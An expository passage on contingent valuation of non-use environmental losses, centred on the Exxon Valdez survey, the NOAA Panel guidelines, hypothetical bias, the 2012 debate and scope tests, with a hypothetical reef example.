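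Willingness to accept is the right measure for a loss that people have already suffered. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) base this on property rights in their report on the Alaska survey, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*. Governments hold the Sound in trust for the public, so Americans owed Exxon nothing for keeping it clean. The value of their loss is the smallest sum they would have accepted to let the spill happen.

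The interviewers nevertheless asked about willingness to pay. People find it hard to take a question about compensation seriously, because they don't think they personally have a right to sell a public place. Willingness to accept compensation is at least as large as willingness to pay, so Carson and colleagues expected that asking about willingness to pay would understate the loss.

The interviewers asked people what they would pay to prevent a second spill that would do the same damage as the Exxon Valdez spill. Ideally, they would have asked what people would have paid on March 23, 1989, to stop the tanker from running aground the next day. But few people can put themselves back in that position and ignore what they have learned since.

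### Eighteen months of preparation

Work on the questionnaire ran from July 1989 to January 1991. It started with focus groups, discussions of up to two hours among 8 to 12 members of the public. Six groups met in the summer of 1989, in Seattle, Anchorage, Baltimore, Fairfax, St. Louis and San Diego, and a seventh in New Orleans in March 1990. Recruiters said only that the discussion would be about public issues, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in the spill.

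Participants in the groups cared a great deal about whether the spill had threatened any species with extinction, so the interviewers' questionnaire stated that it had not threatened any Alaskan bird species. Participants would commit to a first payment and perhaps two or three more years of payments, but they expected the government to change the deal after that, so the researchers settled on a single payment.

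After trial interviews, professional interviewers ran four pilot surveys during 1990. They questioned 105 people in San Jose, 195 in Dayton and Toledo, 244 in rural Georgia and another 176 in Dayton and Toledo. Two of the pilots compared two ways of paying, a tax and higher oil prices (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). The tax produced similar amounts in one pilot and lower amounts in the other. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had also made petrol prices unstable, and worries about that might have affected people's answers. The final survey used the tax.

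### The interview and the vote

The survey firm Westat drew a random sample of about 1,600 homes, of which 176 were vacant. Its interviewers completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75.2 percent excluding vacant homes and households that spoke no English. By chance, the sample included no Alaskan households, so hardly anyone in it would have fished or boated in the Sound regularly. The questionnaire also left out the losses of commercial fishers, who were bringing their own claims. The answers therefore reflect mostly non-use value.

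However, the figure is not purely existence value. About a third of respondents said their household was at least somewhat likely to visit Alaska one day, and some of them may have been willing to pay to keep that option open. The survey did not separate option, bequest and existence value.

Interviews lasted about 40 minutes, and the interviewer spent nearly half the time giving information. They began with general questions, before respondents knew that the survey was about the spill. The interviewer then showed maps and photographs of the Sound, described the oil and the cleanup, and gave estimates of how many animals had died and how many lived in the area. Respondents were also told that natural processes would remove almost all the remaining oil within a few years and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover in three to five years.

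Next, the interviewer said that another spill of this kind was almost certain within ten years without a plan to prevent it. Under the plan, two large Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound to help prevent accidents and to contain the oil if one happened. It would run for ten years, by which time all tankers would need double hulls, and it would protect no other part of the country. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards the plan, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

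Before the vote, the interviewer mentioned respectable reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important uses for the money. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost their household a randomly assigned amount of $10, $30, $60 or $120. If the respondent voted for it, the interviewer asked about a higher amount, and otherwise about a lower one.

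| First amount | Share voting for the plan | Next amount after a vote for | Next amount after any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | $30 | $5 |
| $30 | 52% | $60 | $10 |
| $60 | 51% | $120 | $30 |
| $120 | 34% | $250 | $60 |

A person should vote for the plan if they value it at or above what it would cost them, so the share of people who vote for it at cost A estimates the share whose willingness to pay is A or more. Asking different people about different amounts gives several points on a demand curve without requiring anyone to say exactly what the plan is worth to them.

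### Why a single vote rewards honesty

Suppose the plan is worth $40 to a household and would cost it $30. Voting for the plan raises the household's chance of getting something worth $40 for $30. If the plan would cost $60, the household does best to vote against it. In both cases, the household serves its own interests by voting truthfully.

An open question about how much someone would pay can encourage inaccurate answers. A respondent who expects the tax to rise with the answers has a reason to name too little. Another who wants the plan and doubts they will ever be billed can name far more than they would actually pay.

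According to Carson, the argument that respondents will answer honestly requires that the government can make everyone pay if the plan goes ahead, and that the offer is take-it-or-leave-it and doesn't affect later offers. Respondents must also think the government might take notice of the results. An expert panel convened by a US agency later recommended the same kind of vote.

The argument doesn't show that respondents believed all this. At the end of the interview, 42 percent guessed that Exxon or the oil industry was behind the survey, and only 23 percent guessed the government. People who thought an oil company was polling them may have doubted that their vote would affect policy. These people were willing to pay about as much as other respondents with similar characteristics, which is somewhat reassuring.

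The second vote doesn't meet the conditions, because the offer has changed. Someone who accepted $30 and then hears $60 may suspect that the government will waste the difference, while someone who turned down $30 and then hears $10 may suspect that the cheaper plan is worse. Both suspicions lead to more votes against the plan. Carson and colleagues included the second question anyway because it narrows down each person's willingness to pay, which makes a sample of a given size more informative. Leaving it out lowered their most cautious estimate of the mean by less than $2 and tended to raise the estimates that relied on a smooth curve.

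A vote can also reflect something other than how much a respondent values the Sound. About 18 percent of respondents objected, unprompted, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the plan. Many of them probably cared about the Sound but voted against the tax on principle. And if Sagoff is right that people judge public questions as citizens rather than consumers, respondents in a mock referendum are likely to vote as citizens, and economists then convert those votes into a price.

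### Choices that kept the figure low

When neither theory nor good survey practice favoured one option over another, the researchers took the one that would give the lower figure. They were working for a state that was suing Exxon, so they could expect hostile experts to examine every choice. Apart from asking about willingness to pay, they did the following:

- Interviewers described the lower end of the scientists' damage estimates and the more optimistic recovery times, partly because some studies of the spill were unfinished.
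- They showed photographs of living animals but none of oiled birds.
- Households had to pay all at once, which is harder for poor households than paying in instalments.
- "Not sure" counted as a vote against.
- People who had voted for the plan without much conviction could change their vote to one against it, and ten people did. Interviewers offered nobody the reverse.
- The plan was the only one on offer, even though people might have valued it among several.

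The last choice, valuing the Sound by itself, still gives a figure no higher than the compensation due for its loss, wherever the Sound comes in a sequence of losses. People are willing to pay more for a good valued alone than for the same good late in a sequence, because they have less money left after each payment and the earlier goods may partly replace the later ones. But the compensation they demand usually rises along the sequence, since a person who has already lost other wild places will want more for losing the next.

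Later adjustments suggest that misunderstandings also lowered the figure on balance. The median willingness to pay was about $30. Some respondents expected a second spill to do more damage than the first, and correcting for expectations that were too high or too low reduces the median to $27. Others doubted that the escort ships would work, and correcting only for that raises the median from $30 to $42. Removing only the effect of protests against paying at all raises it from $30 to $37. All three corrections together give $48.

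Despite these cautious choices, the figure could still be too high if many people who vote for a tax in an interview would vote against it in a polling booth. Only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to an amount above 1 percent of their income, which is mildly encouraging.

### From votes to billions of dollars

The two votes give a range for each respondent's willingness to pay. Someone who accepts $10 and refuses $30 would pay an amount between the two. These ranges overlap between versions of the questionnaire, so Carson and colleagues used a statistical method to find the shares of respondents at different levels of willingness to pay that best match all the votes. The method assumes only that support never rises with cost.

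The lowest mean these shares allow comes from placing everyone at the bottom of their interval. Someone between $10 and $30 counts as $10, and someone above $250 counts as $250.

| Willingness to pay | Share of households | Lower end × share |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0.00 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
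| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| More than $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to $53.62, or $53.60 without rounding the shares. The 8.8 percent of households that would pay more than $250 contribute $22, about two fifths of the total. The 28.6 percent in the first row contribute nothing, although some of them would have paid a few dollars.

The table also gives a range for the median. About 54 percent of households would pay more than $30 and about 38 percent more than $60, so the household in the middle is between those amounts. A more exact figure requires a smooth curve. Carson and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe how long machines last:

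share willing to pay at least A = exp(−(A / 58.4)^0.558)

The share is one half when A is about $30, close to the $31 in the 1992 report. To get a national total, Carson and colleagues multiplied the amount per household by 90,838,000, the number of English-speaking households in the United States.

| Statistic | Per household | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Median from the curve | $30.30 | $2.8 billion |
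| Lowest mean the votes allow | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
| Mean from a curve that puts a fifth of households at zero | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |
| Mean from the simple curve | $97.18 | $8.8 billion |

The 1992 report gave only the first total, $2.8 billion, as its estimate of the loss. The 2003 paper added the next two, and the last follows from the same multiplication. The choice of statistic changes the total far more than sampling error does. The 95 percent confidence interval for the median, about $26 to $35, gives a total between $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion.

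The mean is the right statistic for adding up everyone's loss. If three households would pay $0, $30 and $300, their total is $330, but multiplying the median by three gives $90. The median is the largest equal tax that half the households would support. That is useful to know before a referendum, but it gives no extra weight to households that care intensely.

The argument for using the median is that the votes give a better estimate of it than of the mean. Nobody in the final survey heard an amount above $250, so the votes don't show whether the top 8.8 percent would have paid $260 or $2,600. The mean depends on how much they would have paid, which researchers can only estimate from the shape of the curve they choose. The simple Weibull curve implies that nearly 1 percent of households would pay more than $1,000. Nobody in the San Jose pilot was willing to pay that much, although a sample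 of 105 people is too small to rule out the curve's estimate.

Even the median is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. In the unweighted first votes, just over half still favored the plan at $60. The lower median comes from weighting the sample, using the second votes and fitting a curve.

The results were stable over time. Carson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the distributions from surveys in Dayton and Toledo at three points within a year, and another organisation repeated the national survey two years later with almost identical results. The figure is therefore unlikely to reflect a passing mood, but any error built into the questionnaire would have been repeated each time.

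### The survey figure beside other figures

*Lost Recreational Value from the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2016) explains that the $3.8 million estimate of lost recreation covered fishing, boating, hunting and hiking trips in 1989. The survey's lowest total is more than 700 times as large.

The recreation figure was itself open to dispute. *A Preliminary Economic Analysis of Recreational Fishing Losses* (Carson and Hanemann 1992), prepared for the state, puts the loss from sport fishing alone between about $3.6 million and $50.5 million, with a figure of $31 million near the middle of the range. The low estimate multiplies 17,923 lost days in the spill area by $204 a day. The high estimate uses a higher value per day and covers two years and the whole of southcentral Alaska.

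The estimated loss of sport fishing depends heavily on the area covered and also on the baseline year. Between 1988 and 1989, the number of fishing days fell by 17,923 in the spill area but by 96,558 in southcentral Alaska as a whole. Sport fishing had been growing before the spill, so comparing 1989 with an earlier year understates the loss, and a researcher who compared 1989 with 1987 in the spill area alone could find no loss at all. Visitors who came because of the spill, such as cleanup workers and reporters, may also have hidden part of the loss by fishing themselves. But even the $50.5 million estimate is less than a fiftieth of $2.8 billion, so whether to count non-use value matters much more than how to count fishing trips.

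In October 1991, Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government. According to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council, which manages the restoration money, Exxon agreed to pay $900 million over ten years in the civil case and $100 million in criminal restitution. A court also fined the company $150 million but forgave $125 million. In a speech for the National Wildlife Federation, Campbell valued the settlement at about $475 million instead of the advertised $1 billion, partly because Exxon could spread the payments over a decade.

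Sources disagree about how much the survey influenced the settlement. Carson writes that the state shared the results with Exxon and that the parties then settled for about $3 billion, including about $2 billion Exxon spent on cleanup and restoration. Randall writes that the parties negotiated compensation before the valuation studies were complete. Both accounts are consistent with the dates, because Exxon could have seen early results before the studies were finished. Interviewing began in January 1991, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the signed settlement that October, and the final report is dated November 1992.

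The match between $2.8 billion and $3 billion is weak evidence that the survey was accurate. Respondents were valuing the damage that occurred despite the cleanup, so the cost of the cleanup should not count as compensation for it. The $1 billion settlement is a better comparison, and it is about a third of the survey's lowest total. But a settlement also reflects what each side expects to happen in court, and here it was unclear whether maritime law would limit Exxon's liability to the value of the ship and its cargo, or whether a judge would accept the survey.

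The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the escort plan, and consumers pay for it through higher oil prices. In 1992, a tanker with steering trouble came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort pushed it away.

### People who learn of the damage from the interviewer

All respondents knew about the damage by the time they voted, and more than 90 percent said they had already heard of this spill. Dunford and colleagues' rule, which excludes people unaware of a damaged resource, would therefore have removed few of them.

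A survey about the crushed reef would be very different, because the interviewer would be telling nearly everyone about it for the first time. Suppose that 1 percent of 90 million households care about the reef and will hear of its loss. Another 2 percent care about it but will never hear of its loss. The other 97 percent don't know it exists. Interviewers describe the reef to a sample from all three groups and find that households in each group would pay an average of $5 to save it.

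| Whose loss counts | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Informed admirers | 900,000 | $4.5 million |
| All admirers | 2.7 million | $13.5 million |
| Everyone, as if informed | 90 million | $450 million |

The largest total is 100 times the smallest, while the choice between the median and the various means in the Alaska survey changed the answer by a factor of about three. Choosing between the rows depends on the theory of well-being behind the analysis, or on a decision to count preferences for some other reason, so a larger sample or a better questionnaire would not help. If only experience matters, the first row counts the right people, but $5 may still be the wrong amount, because people were paying to save a reef rather than to spare themselves bad news.

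Some accounts of non-use value clearly favour the first row. Soon after the Alaska spill, the economists Myrick Freeman and Raymond Kopp wrote in Resources that this part of the damage comes from "society's knowledge that a unique natural environment has been injured". The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Passive Use* ties these injuries to public perceptions, and counts them as healed once people perceive that the area's aesthetic and intrinsic values are no longer diminished. Taken literally, this means a convincing false report would repair the loss. In practice, the Council has not relied on perceptions alone, and by 2006 it had also protected more than 630,000 acres of habitat.

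The vote in the Alaska survey fits the other rows better. Respondents could vote to pay for escort ships that would keep oil out of the Sound, but the survey didn't offer a cheaper plan to keep the next spill out of the news. Their votes are therefore evidence that they cared about the Sound itself. But the votes can't show how much of the $30 was for the Sound and how much was for avoiding their own distress, because the ships would have protected the Sound and spared them the distress.

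A further survey could try to separate the two by asking one group to vote on protecting reefs whose loss would make the news, and another to vote on protecting similar reefs whose loss nobody would ever report. If both groups would pay about the same, people's existence preferences don't depend on finding out about the loss. A government would then learn what people want, but not whether those who value the reefs are worse off when the reefs are lost without their knowing.

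### Choice experiments

The Alaska survey valued one plan to prevent one set of injuries. A government that wants to know how the value changes with the size of the reef or the speed of its recovery would need a new survey for each combination. Choice experiments, the main alternative, deal with several features at once. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach* treats them as a form of contingent valuation and points out that market data often cover too narrow a range of conditions to be much use.

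In a choice experiment, each respondent sees a series of menus. One menu might offer a plan that protects two reefs for $10, a plan that protects five reefs for $30, and no plan at no cost. The next menu changes the numbers, and after many such choices researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each feature. A simple version gives every option a score:

score = a × reefs protected − b × years to recover − c × cost in dollars

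People are more likely to choose options with higher scores. If one more reef raises the score by 0.08 and one more dollar of cost lowers it by 0.02, people will on average give up $4 for another reef, since 0.08 / 0.02 = 4. The same division gives the value of recovering a year sooner. Researchers can then estimate the value of combinations that weren't on any of the menus, as long as the simple sum describes fairly well how people choose.

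A designer of a side-effect measure might find this more useful than a single total, because a system will encounter many reefs of different sizes. But respondents still have to learn about the reefs from the interviewer, so the problem of whom to count remains. The series of menus also weakens the argument that respondents will answer honestly. Someone who would pay $30 for five reefs may reject that plan, hoping a later menu will offer them for $15.

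## Whether people would pay what they say

The households in the Alaska survey voted on a tax that nobody ever collected. If many of them would have refused to pay a real one, the $2.8 billion overstates their loss. The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. Economists can measure it for many goods. For a beach, for example, they can compare people's survey answers with the trips they take there. But nobody sells the survival of a deep-sea reef, so there is no purchase to compare with what an admirer says they would pay.

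In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) wrote that the lack of an outside check made every other criticism of these surveys more important. They added that any other way of valuing non-use losses would have the same disadvantage.

### The NOAA Panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) is the US agency responsible for coastal waters. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required it to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills. The *Ohio* decision had just confirmed that non-use losses could count, so NOAA had to decide whether surveys could measure them.

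Exxon, which had an interest in the answer, paid for research into whether surveys could measure non-use value at all. Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing markets*, explains that companies in its position usually criticised the government's figure and offered a lower one. Exxon settled the Alaska case in 1991, but the research could still influence NOAA's rules. The researchers presented their work in 1992 at a meeting that became infamous for bad feeling, and the economist Jerry Hausman edited the resulting book.

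Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired NOAA's panel. The other members were three economists and a survey researcher, Howard Schuman. Arrow already viewed the method fairly favourably. At a government-sponsored meeting in 1984, he had said that estimates could be informative even if they were off by 50 percent in either direction.

Besides the missing outside check, the Panel had six main concerns:

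- Some answers seem inconsistent with rational choice, as when people would pay no more to save many birds than to save a few.
- Some amounts seem too large, given how many other programmes people might be asked to support.
- Few surveys had forcefully reminded people that their budgets are limited.
- It is hard to give people enough information about a programme and to be sure they accept it.
- It can be hard to decide whose values belong in the total.
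- People may be expressing public spirit, or enjoying the "warm glow" of giving, rather than valuing the programme itself.

The fifth concern matters most for the reef, but the Panel treated it mainly as a legal matter. Officials sue on behalf of a group that the law defines, and people outside the group don't count even if they have lost something. That rule works in court but doesn't help anyone decide whether uninformed admirers have lost anything.

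The Panel's guidelines largely follow the Alaska survey, which used long interviews, a vote on a tax and generally cautious choices. Going beyond that survey, the Panel recommends that interviewers remind people of similar undamaged places just before the vote, offer a "no answer" option, and ask people why they voted as they did. It also recommends having some respondents mark a ballot and put it in a sealed box, to test whether people vote for a plan to please the interviewer.

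The Panel placed the burden of proof on the people who design the survey. It would judge the findings unreliable if any of these faults appeared:

- Many people refused to take part or to answer the main question.
- The values responded too little to the size of the damage.
- Respondents didn't understand the task.
- They didn't believe that the resource would fully recover.
- They didn't explain their votes by referring to the plan's cost or value.

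Arrow and colleagues thought even the Alaska survey had not done enough to test whether people believed what interviewers told them about the Sound's recovery.

The Panel concluded that good surveys can produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process", in which lawyers for each side would argue about how far to trust the figure. The Panel expected people to overstate what they would really pay, but thought that cautious survey design might offset this bias or even overcorrect for it. That is possible, but nobody can tell from the design alone. The size of the bias is unknown, so the final figure could be too high or too low.

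### Experiments with real money

Where there is no purchase to observe, researchers can give people a chance to donate. Arrow and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, Seip and Strand (1992) asked people in Norway what they would pay to join an environmental organisation, then gave some of them the chance to contribute. People paid significantly less than they had said they would.

The second experiment is closer to existence value. Duffield and Patterson (1991) studied two Montana rivers where two rare fish species spawn, which most people probably cared about mainly for their non-use value. The researchers asked one sample whether they would contribute to a conservation group that would keep enough water in the rivers, and asked a similar sample to actually contribute. More people were willing to contribute when the question was hypothetical, but the average size of a contribution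 was about the same in both groups.

If this pattern is reliable, analysts could correct for it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 households say they would give $20, but only 50 out of another 1,000 give it when asked for cash. The survey average is $2 per household and the actual average is $1, so an analyst could halve the results of later surveys. Duffield and Patterson hoped that the overstatement would be small and predictable enough for such a discount. The Panel doubted that any mechanical correction would work. An analyst would also have to assume that people exaggerate as much about a deep-sea reef as about a river in Montana, and there are no actual payments for the reef to check this against.

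Bias also appears with things people buy and sell. In a study of strawberries, the survey overestimated how many people would buy at each price, sometimes by as much as 50 percent. The Panel noted that this study was fairly casual by later standards. In a 1979 study, the amounts hunters said they would accept for a goose-hunting permit were about 60 percent higher than what they accepted in cash.

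An analysis by Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) combined many comparisons of this kind. According to Carson, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay $1.35 for every dollar they actually paid. A few very large ratios made the mean higher. An earlier review by List and Gallet (2001) also supported the concern that surveys overstate values.

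A ratio of 1.35 would matter a lot to a company paying damages, but it would change few conclusions about non-use value. Dividing the Alaska survey's $2.8 billion by 1.35 leaves about $2.1 billion, still more than 500 times the $3.8 million estimate for lost recreation. The correction also has a much smaller effect than the choice of whose losses to count, which changed the total for the reef by a factor of 100. However, 1.35 may not be the right correction for Alaska.

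Comparisons with behaviour outside experiments point the other way. Carson and three colleagues collected 616 comparisons from 83 studies between survey values and values inferred from what people did, such as how far they travelled to fish or how much more they paid for a house near a pleasant view. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the inferred values. Carson warns that published studies tend to report either a close match or a very large gap, so critics and defenders of surveys could each pick results that support their view. A more important limit for the reef is that values can be inferred from behaviour only when people use the thing being valued. The comparisons show that surveys can do well on uses such as fishing trips, which is encouraging, but they don't show that surveys do equally well on existence value.

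### Why donations are a poor test

People may donate less than they pledge even if they know exactly what a good is worth to them. Suppose a conservation group wants to protect the reef, and the reef's survival is worth $20 to a woman who admires it. If the group asks whether she would contribute, she has a reason to say yes, because the group is more likely to launch an appeal if it expects support. Once the appeal begins, she has a reason to give nothing and hope that others give enough. She may therefore pledge $20 and donate nothing, even though the reef is still worth $20 to her.

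Carson uses this argument to question experiments like those in Norway and Montana. He thinks the puzzle is why the gap between pledges and donations isn't larger. The argument shows that real donations may understate the reef's value to donors, but not that the pledges were accurate, since someone who values the reef at $5 could also pledge $20 at no cost.

Incentives can also make people understate what they would pay. In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson predicted that people would pretend to care less about a public good than they do, so that others would bear more of the cost. People also tend to understate their interest in ordinary products that are already on sale, which may encourage the company to cut the price. But they tend to exaggerate their interest in a new product, which encourages a company to sell it.

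A vote on a compulsory tax avoids the problem with donations, because nobody can support the plan and then leave others to pay. The Panel therefore suggested testing surveys against real referendums. Carson reports that a few US studies have done this with almost the same wording as the ballot, and that the survey results came close to the actual vote. These are the most relevant tests for the Alaska survey, which also asked people to vote on a tax.

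However, the ballots usually concerned things that people valued partly because they used them. Such votes are also rare at state or local level and don't happen nationally in the United States. Voters may have heard weeks of argument about a proposal, while someone who first hears of a reef from an interviewer has only the length of the interview to think about it. So a survey that predicts a vote on a local park could still be wrong about what people would pay for the reef.

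### Warnings, oaths and unsure answers

Researchers have tried several ways to bring answers closer to real payments. One is to warn people before the question that it is hypothetical and that others tend to exaggerate in such surveys. Economists call this warning "cheap talk". Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, report that it doesn't always lower the stated values. Lower values may not be more accurate either, because the warning draws special attention to the cost, and people told that their answers may not matter could take less care.

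Another method is to ask respondents to sign an oath to tell the truth. The oath seems to work mainly by making people more committed and attentive, but researchers don't know exactly how it affects answers. Johnston and colleagues knew of no research on combining such methods in the same survey.

Analysts can also discount unsure answers after the survey. Suppose 45 percent of people vote for a plan to protect the reef, 35 percent vote against it and 20 percent don't know. Leaving out the last group gives 56 percent support, while counting them as votes against gives 45 percent. Some evidence supports the second approach. When surveys don't offer a "no answer" option, the people who would have chosen it tend to vote no. When analysts count "don't know" as no, support in surveys also looks clearly low in the comparisons with real ballots.

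A stricter method is to ask people who vote for the plan how sure they are, and count only those who are very sure. The difficulty is choosing the cutoff. A researcher studying strawberries could choose the one that best matches real purchases, but any cutoff for the reef would have to come from some other good, just as the discount from Montana would.

### Making the answers matter

According to Johnston and colleagues, the most promising remedy is to make the survey consequential, which means that people think their answers might affect the decision and that they will have to pay if the plan goes ahead. People have no reason to answer carefully if they think nobody will read the results, or to consider the cost if they never expect to receive a bill.

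In theory, any chance of influencing the decision is enough to make people answer truthfully, but experiments suggest that they need more than this. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) found that truthful answers required a binding payment and more than a weak chance of affecting the outcome. Carson, Groves and List (2014) also found that people answered more truthfully when their choices had consequences.

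These results weaken the evidence from laboratory studies of hypothetical bias. In many of those studies, researchers repeatedly told students that their answers would have no effect on anything, whereas a good survey tries to convince people that their answers could have an effect. But respondents may still doubt a believable policy, and many people who took the Alaska survey suspected that the oil industry was behind the survey.

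The remedy also creates an ethical problem. Johnston and colleagues warn that researchers may deceive people into thinking a plan is under consideration when it isn't. An AI designer might want values for hundreds of reefs and other things that a system could damage, but no government is considering a policy for most of them. The designer would have to ask about real decisions, such as which areas the company's vehicles must avoid, or accept answers that won't affect any decision.

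### The 2012 exchange

In 2012, the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three articles on whether contingent valuation had improved since the Exxon Valdez spill. In the most critical, *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) argued that surveys still overstate values because the payments are hypothetical. He argued that two other old problems also remained. There was still a gap between what people say they would pay for a good and what they would accept as compensation for losing it, and answers still barely changed with the size of the good. He suspected that many respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

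Hausman also complained that when critics find a fault in a survey, defenders say that particular survey was badly designed, and then the next survey has the same fault. This complaint is fair if defenders decide what counts as good design only after seeing the results. It has less force against the argument about consequences, which predicts in advance when people will exaggerate.

In reply to the charge of hypothetical bias, Carson accepted that surveys with no consequences can overstate values. He argued that surveys asking people to vote on a compulsory payment tend, if anything, to understate values where they can be checked against other evidence. That evidence comes mostly from things people use and from a few ballots, so it supports his general view of well-designed surveys better than it supports any particular estimate of existence value.

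Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, took a position between the two. They asked whether survey values had become reliable enough for policy and litigation, and offered a framework for judging the evidence. Like Carson, they found the comparisons with ballots favourable to the surveys. They also noted that few laboratory studies of hypothetical bias gave people a reason to answer truthfully, and that it is unclear how the payments in those studies relate to people's true values.

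Hausman and Carson also disagreed about what to do without a reliable figure. Carson argued that leaving out a survey value means treating something the public cares about as worthless, which is almost never right. Hausman thought "no number" was better than a number from a survey, and that such surveys should have no weight in public decisions. He did not conclude that nature has no value, and legislators could still decide what to protect, or experts could work out how to restore what a polluter had damaged.

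Which of them is right depends partly on how the decision is made. A legislature can debate the loss of the reef without a figure, but an agency that only compares totals needs one to take the loss into account. An uncertain figure may be better for the agency than none, provided the agency reports the uncertainty.

Both sides had connections to the parties in the Exxon Valdez case. Hausman's criticism began with research Exxon funded, some of which he wrote with the economist Peter Diamond. Carson disclosed that he had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment and had worked for government agencies for 30 years, though he wasn't paid for the article. Hausman remarked that governments had paid for most of the research in the two decades since. Banzhaf, whose history of the dispute doesn't particularly favor either side, disclosed that he had once worked with some of the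 researchers Exxon funded. These connections are a reason to check which comparisons each writer chose, but they don't make the comparisons wrong.

Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) soon replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?*. They argued that hypothetical bias raises questions about people's incentives in real settings as well as hypothetical ones, and that surveys can help answer them. They thought it was too early to dismiss the method, but did not claim to have settled the debate in its favour.

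### The 2017 guidance and online samples

By 2011, researchers had produced at least 7,500 studies that used surveys to value goods, and many reviewers still judged new ones by the Panel's guidelines. Johnston and colleagues set out to replace those guidelines with advice that reflected two more decades of research. Their group included Michael Hanemann, who had worked on the Alaska survey, and Kevin Boyle, who had worked on a study that Exxon funded. Their guidance also covers choice experiments and uses other than US lawsuits.

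| Subject | NOAA Panel, 1993 | Johnston and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach people | Usually face to face, sometimes by telephone | Whatever suits the study, with caution about telephones |
| Main question | A vote in a referendum | Preferably a single yes-or-no choice, with a referendum where that is realistic |
| "No answer" option | Always offer it | Not always necessary |
| Paying or accepting | Ask about willingness to pay | Usually the same, but ask about willingness to accept where suitable and feasible |
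| Judging the results | Certain faults make a survey unreliable | Weigh the evidence from several tests |

The last change gives less weight to a single bad result, because any one test may rest on doubtful assumptions. It also makes a survey harder to reject, since the survey's defenders can always point to other evidence. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about what would show that the method as a whole is valid or invalid.

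Face-to-face interviews are expensive, and most researchers never adopted the Panel's advice to use them. Many now use online panels, whose members have volunteered to take surveys. A researcher can choose members so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and income, but volunteers may still differ from other people in ways that nobody has measured, which could easily include how much they care about distant reefs.

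A review of 17 studies found only minor differences between values from internet surveys and values from other surveys. This suggests that moving a survey online doesn't usually change the result much. The values could still be inaccurate, because both kinds of survey could miss the same people or share the same hypothetical bias. Johnston and colleagues describe a better way to draw an online sample, which is to mail invitations to randomly chosen addresses and ask people to answer on a website.

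That method still doesn't account for people who ignore the invitation. If the letter mentions a reef, people who love the sea may be more likely to reply. Suppose 30 percent of households respond and would pay an average of $40 to protect the reef. If the rest would pay the same average, the total for 90 million households is $3.6 billion. If the rest would pay nothing, it is $1.08 billion. The higher total is more than three times the lower one, whereas the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments is 1.35. Johnston and colleagues recommend reporting totals under several such assumptions, along with any evidence of how nonrespondents differ from respondents.

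## Whether stated values follow the size of the loss

If people overstated every amount by the same 35 percent, a designer could still use surveys to rank losses and set larger penalties for larger ones. Surveys are much less useful if people name about the same amount whatever the size of the loss. Suppose households say they would pay $40 to save one reef and $41 to save a hundred. If a system had already crushed one reef, a penalty based on those figures would do almost nothing to stop it from crushing the other ninety-nine.

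### Embedding, scope and adding up

Critics of contingent valuation often call this problem embedding, but Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the word has covered several different findings. In the narrow sense, embedding means that people value a good less as part of something larger, or after other goods, than by itself. Economists expect some drop, because people have less money left and the earlier goods may partly replace the later ones. In the broad sense, people would pay about the same for one reef as for five, which economists don't expect from anyone who wants more reefs to survive.

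In a scope test, researchers ask one group what they would pay for a small good and a similar group what they would pay for a larger one, then check whether the second group would pay more. They prefer separate groups because a person who answers both questions can see that they ought to offer more for the larger good.

An adding-up test is stricter and needs a third group. Suppose there are five reefs:

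| Group | What the interviewer offers | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protection for one reef | $20 |
| B | Protection for all five reefs | $50 |
| C | Protection for the other four, when the first is already safe and has cost the household $20 | $30 |

These answers pass the scope test because $50 is more than $20. They pass the adding-up test because $20 and $30 make $50. If group C offered $45 instead of $30, the answers would still pass the scope test, but they would fail the adding-up test because the parts would come to $65.

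Group C has to know that the first reef is safe and paid for. People asked about only the four reefs might say $45 without being inconsistent, and the difference between $45 and $30 would be embedding in the narrow sense.

### Ontario's lakes and the warm glow

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised the problem at a government workshop in 1984. In a short telephone survey, Toronto residents had said how much more tax they would pay to prevent a drop in fish populations. He reported that they would pay only slightly more to protect all the lakes in Ontario than those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman thought they were expressing an ideology rather than an economic value.

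The result became a standard criticism of contingent valuation, although Kahneman never published a statistical test of it. Carson estimated the amounts from Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay about 50 percent more for the whole province. That is more than slight, but it could still be far too little for such a large increase in the number of lakes.

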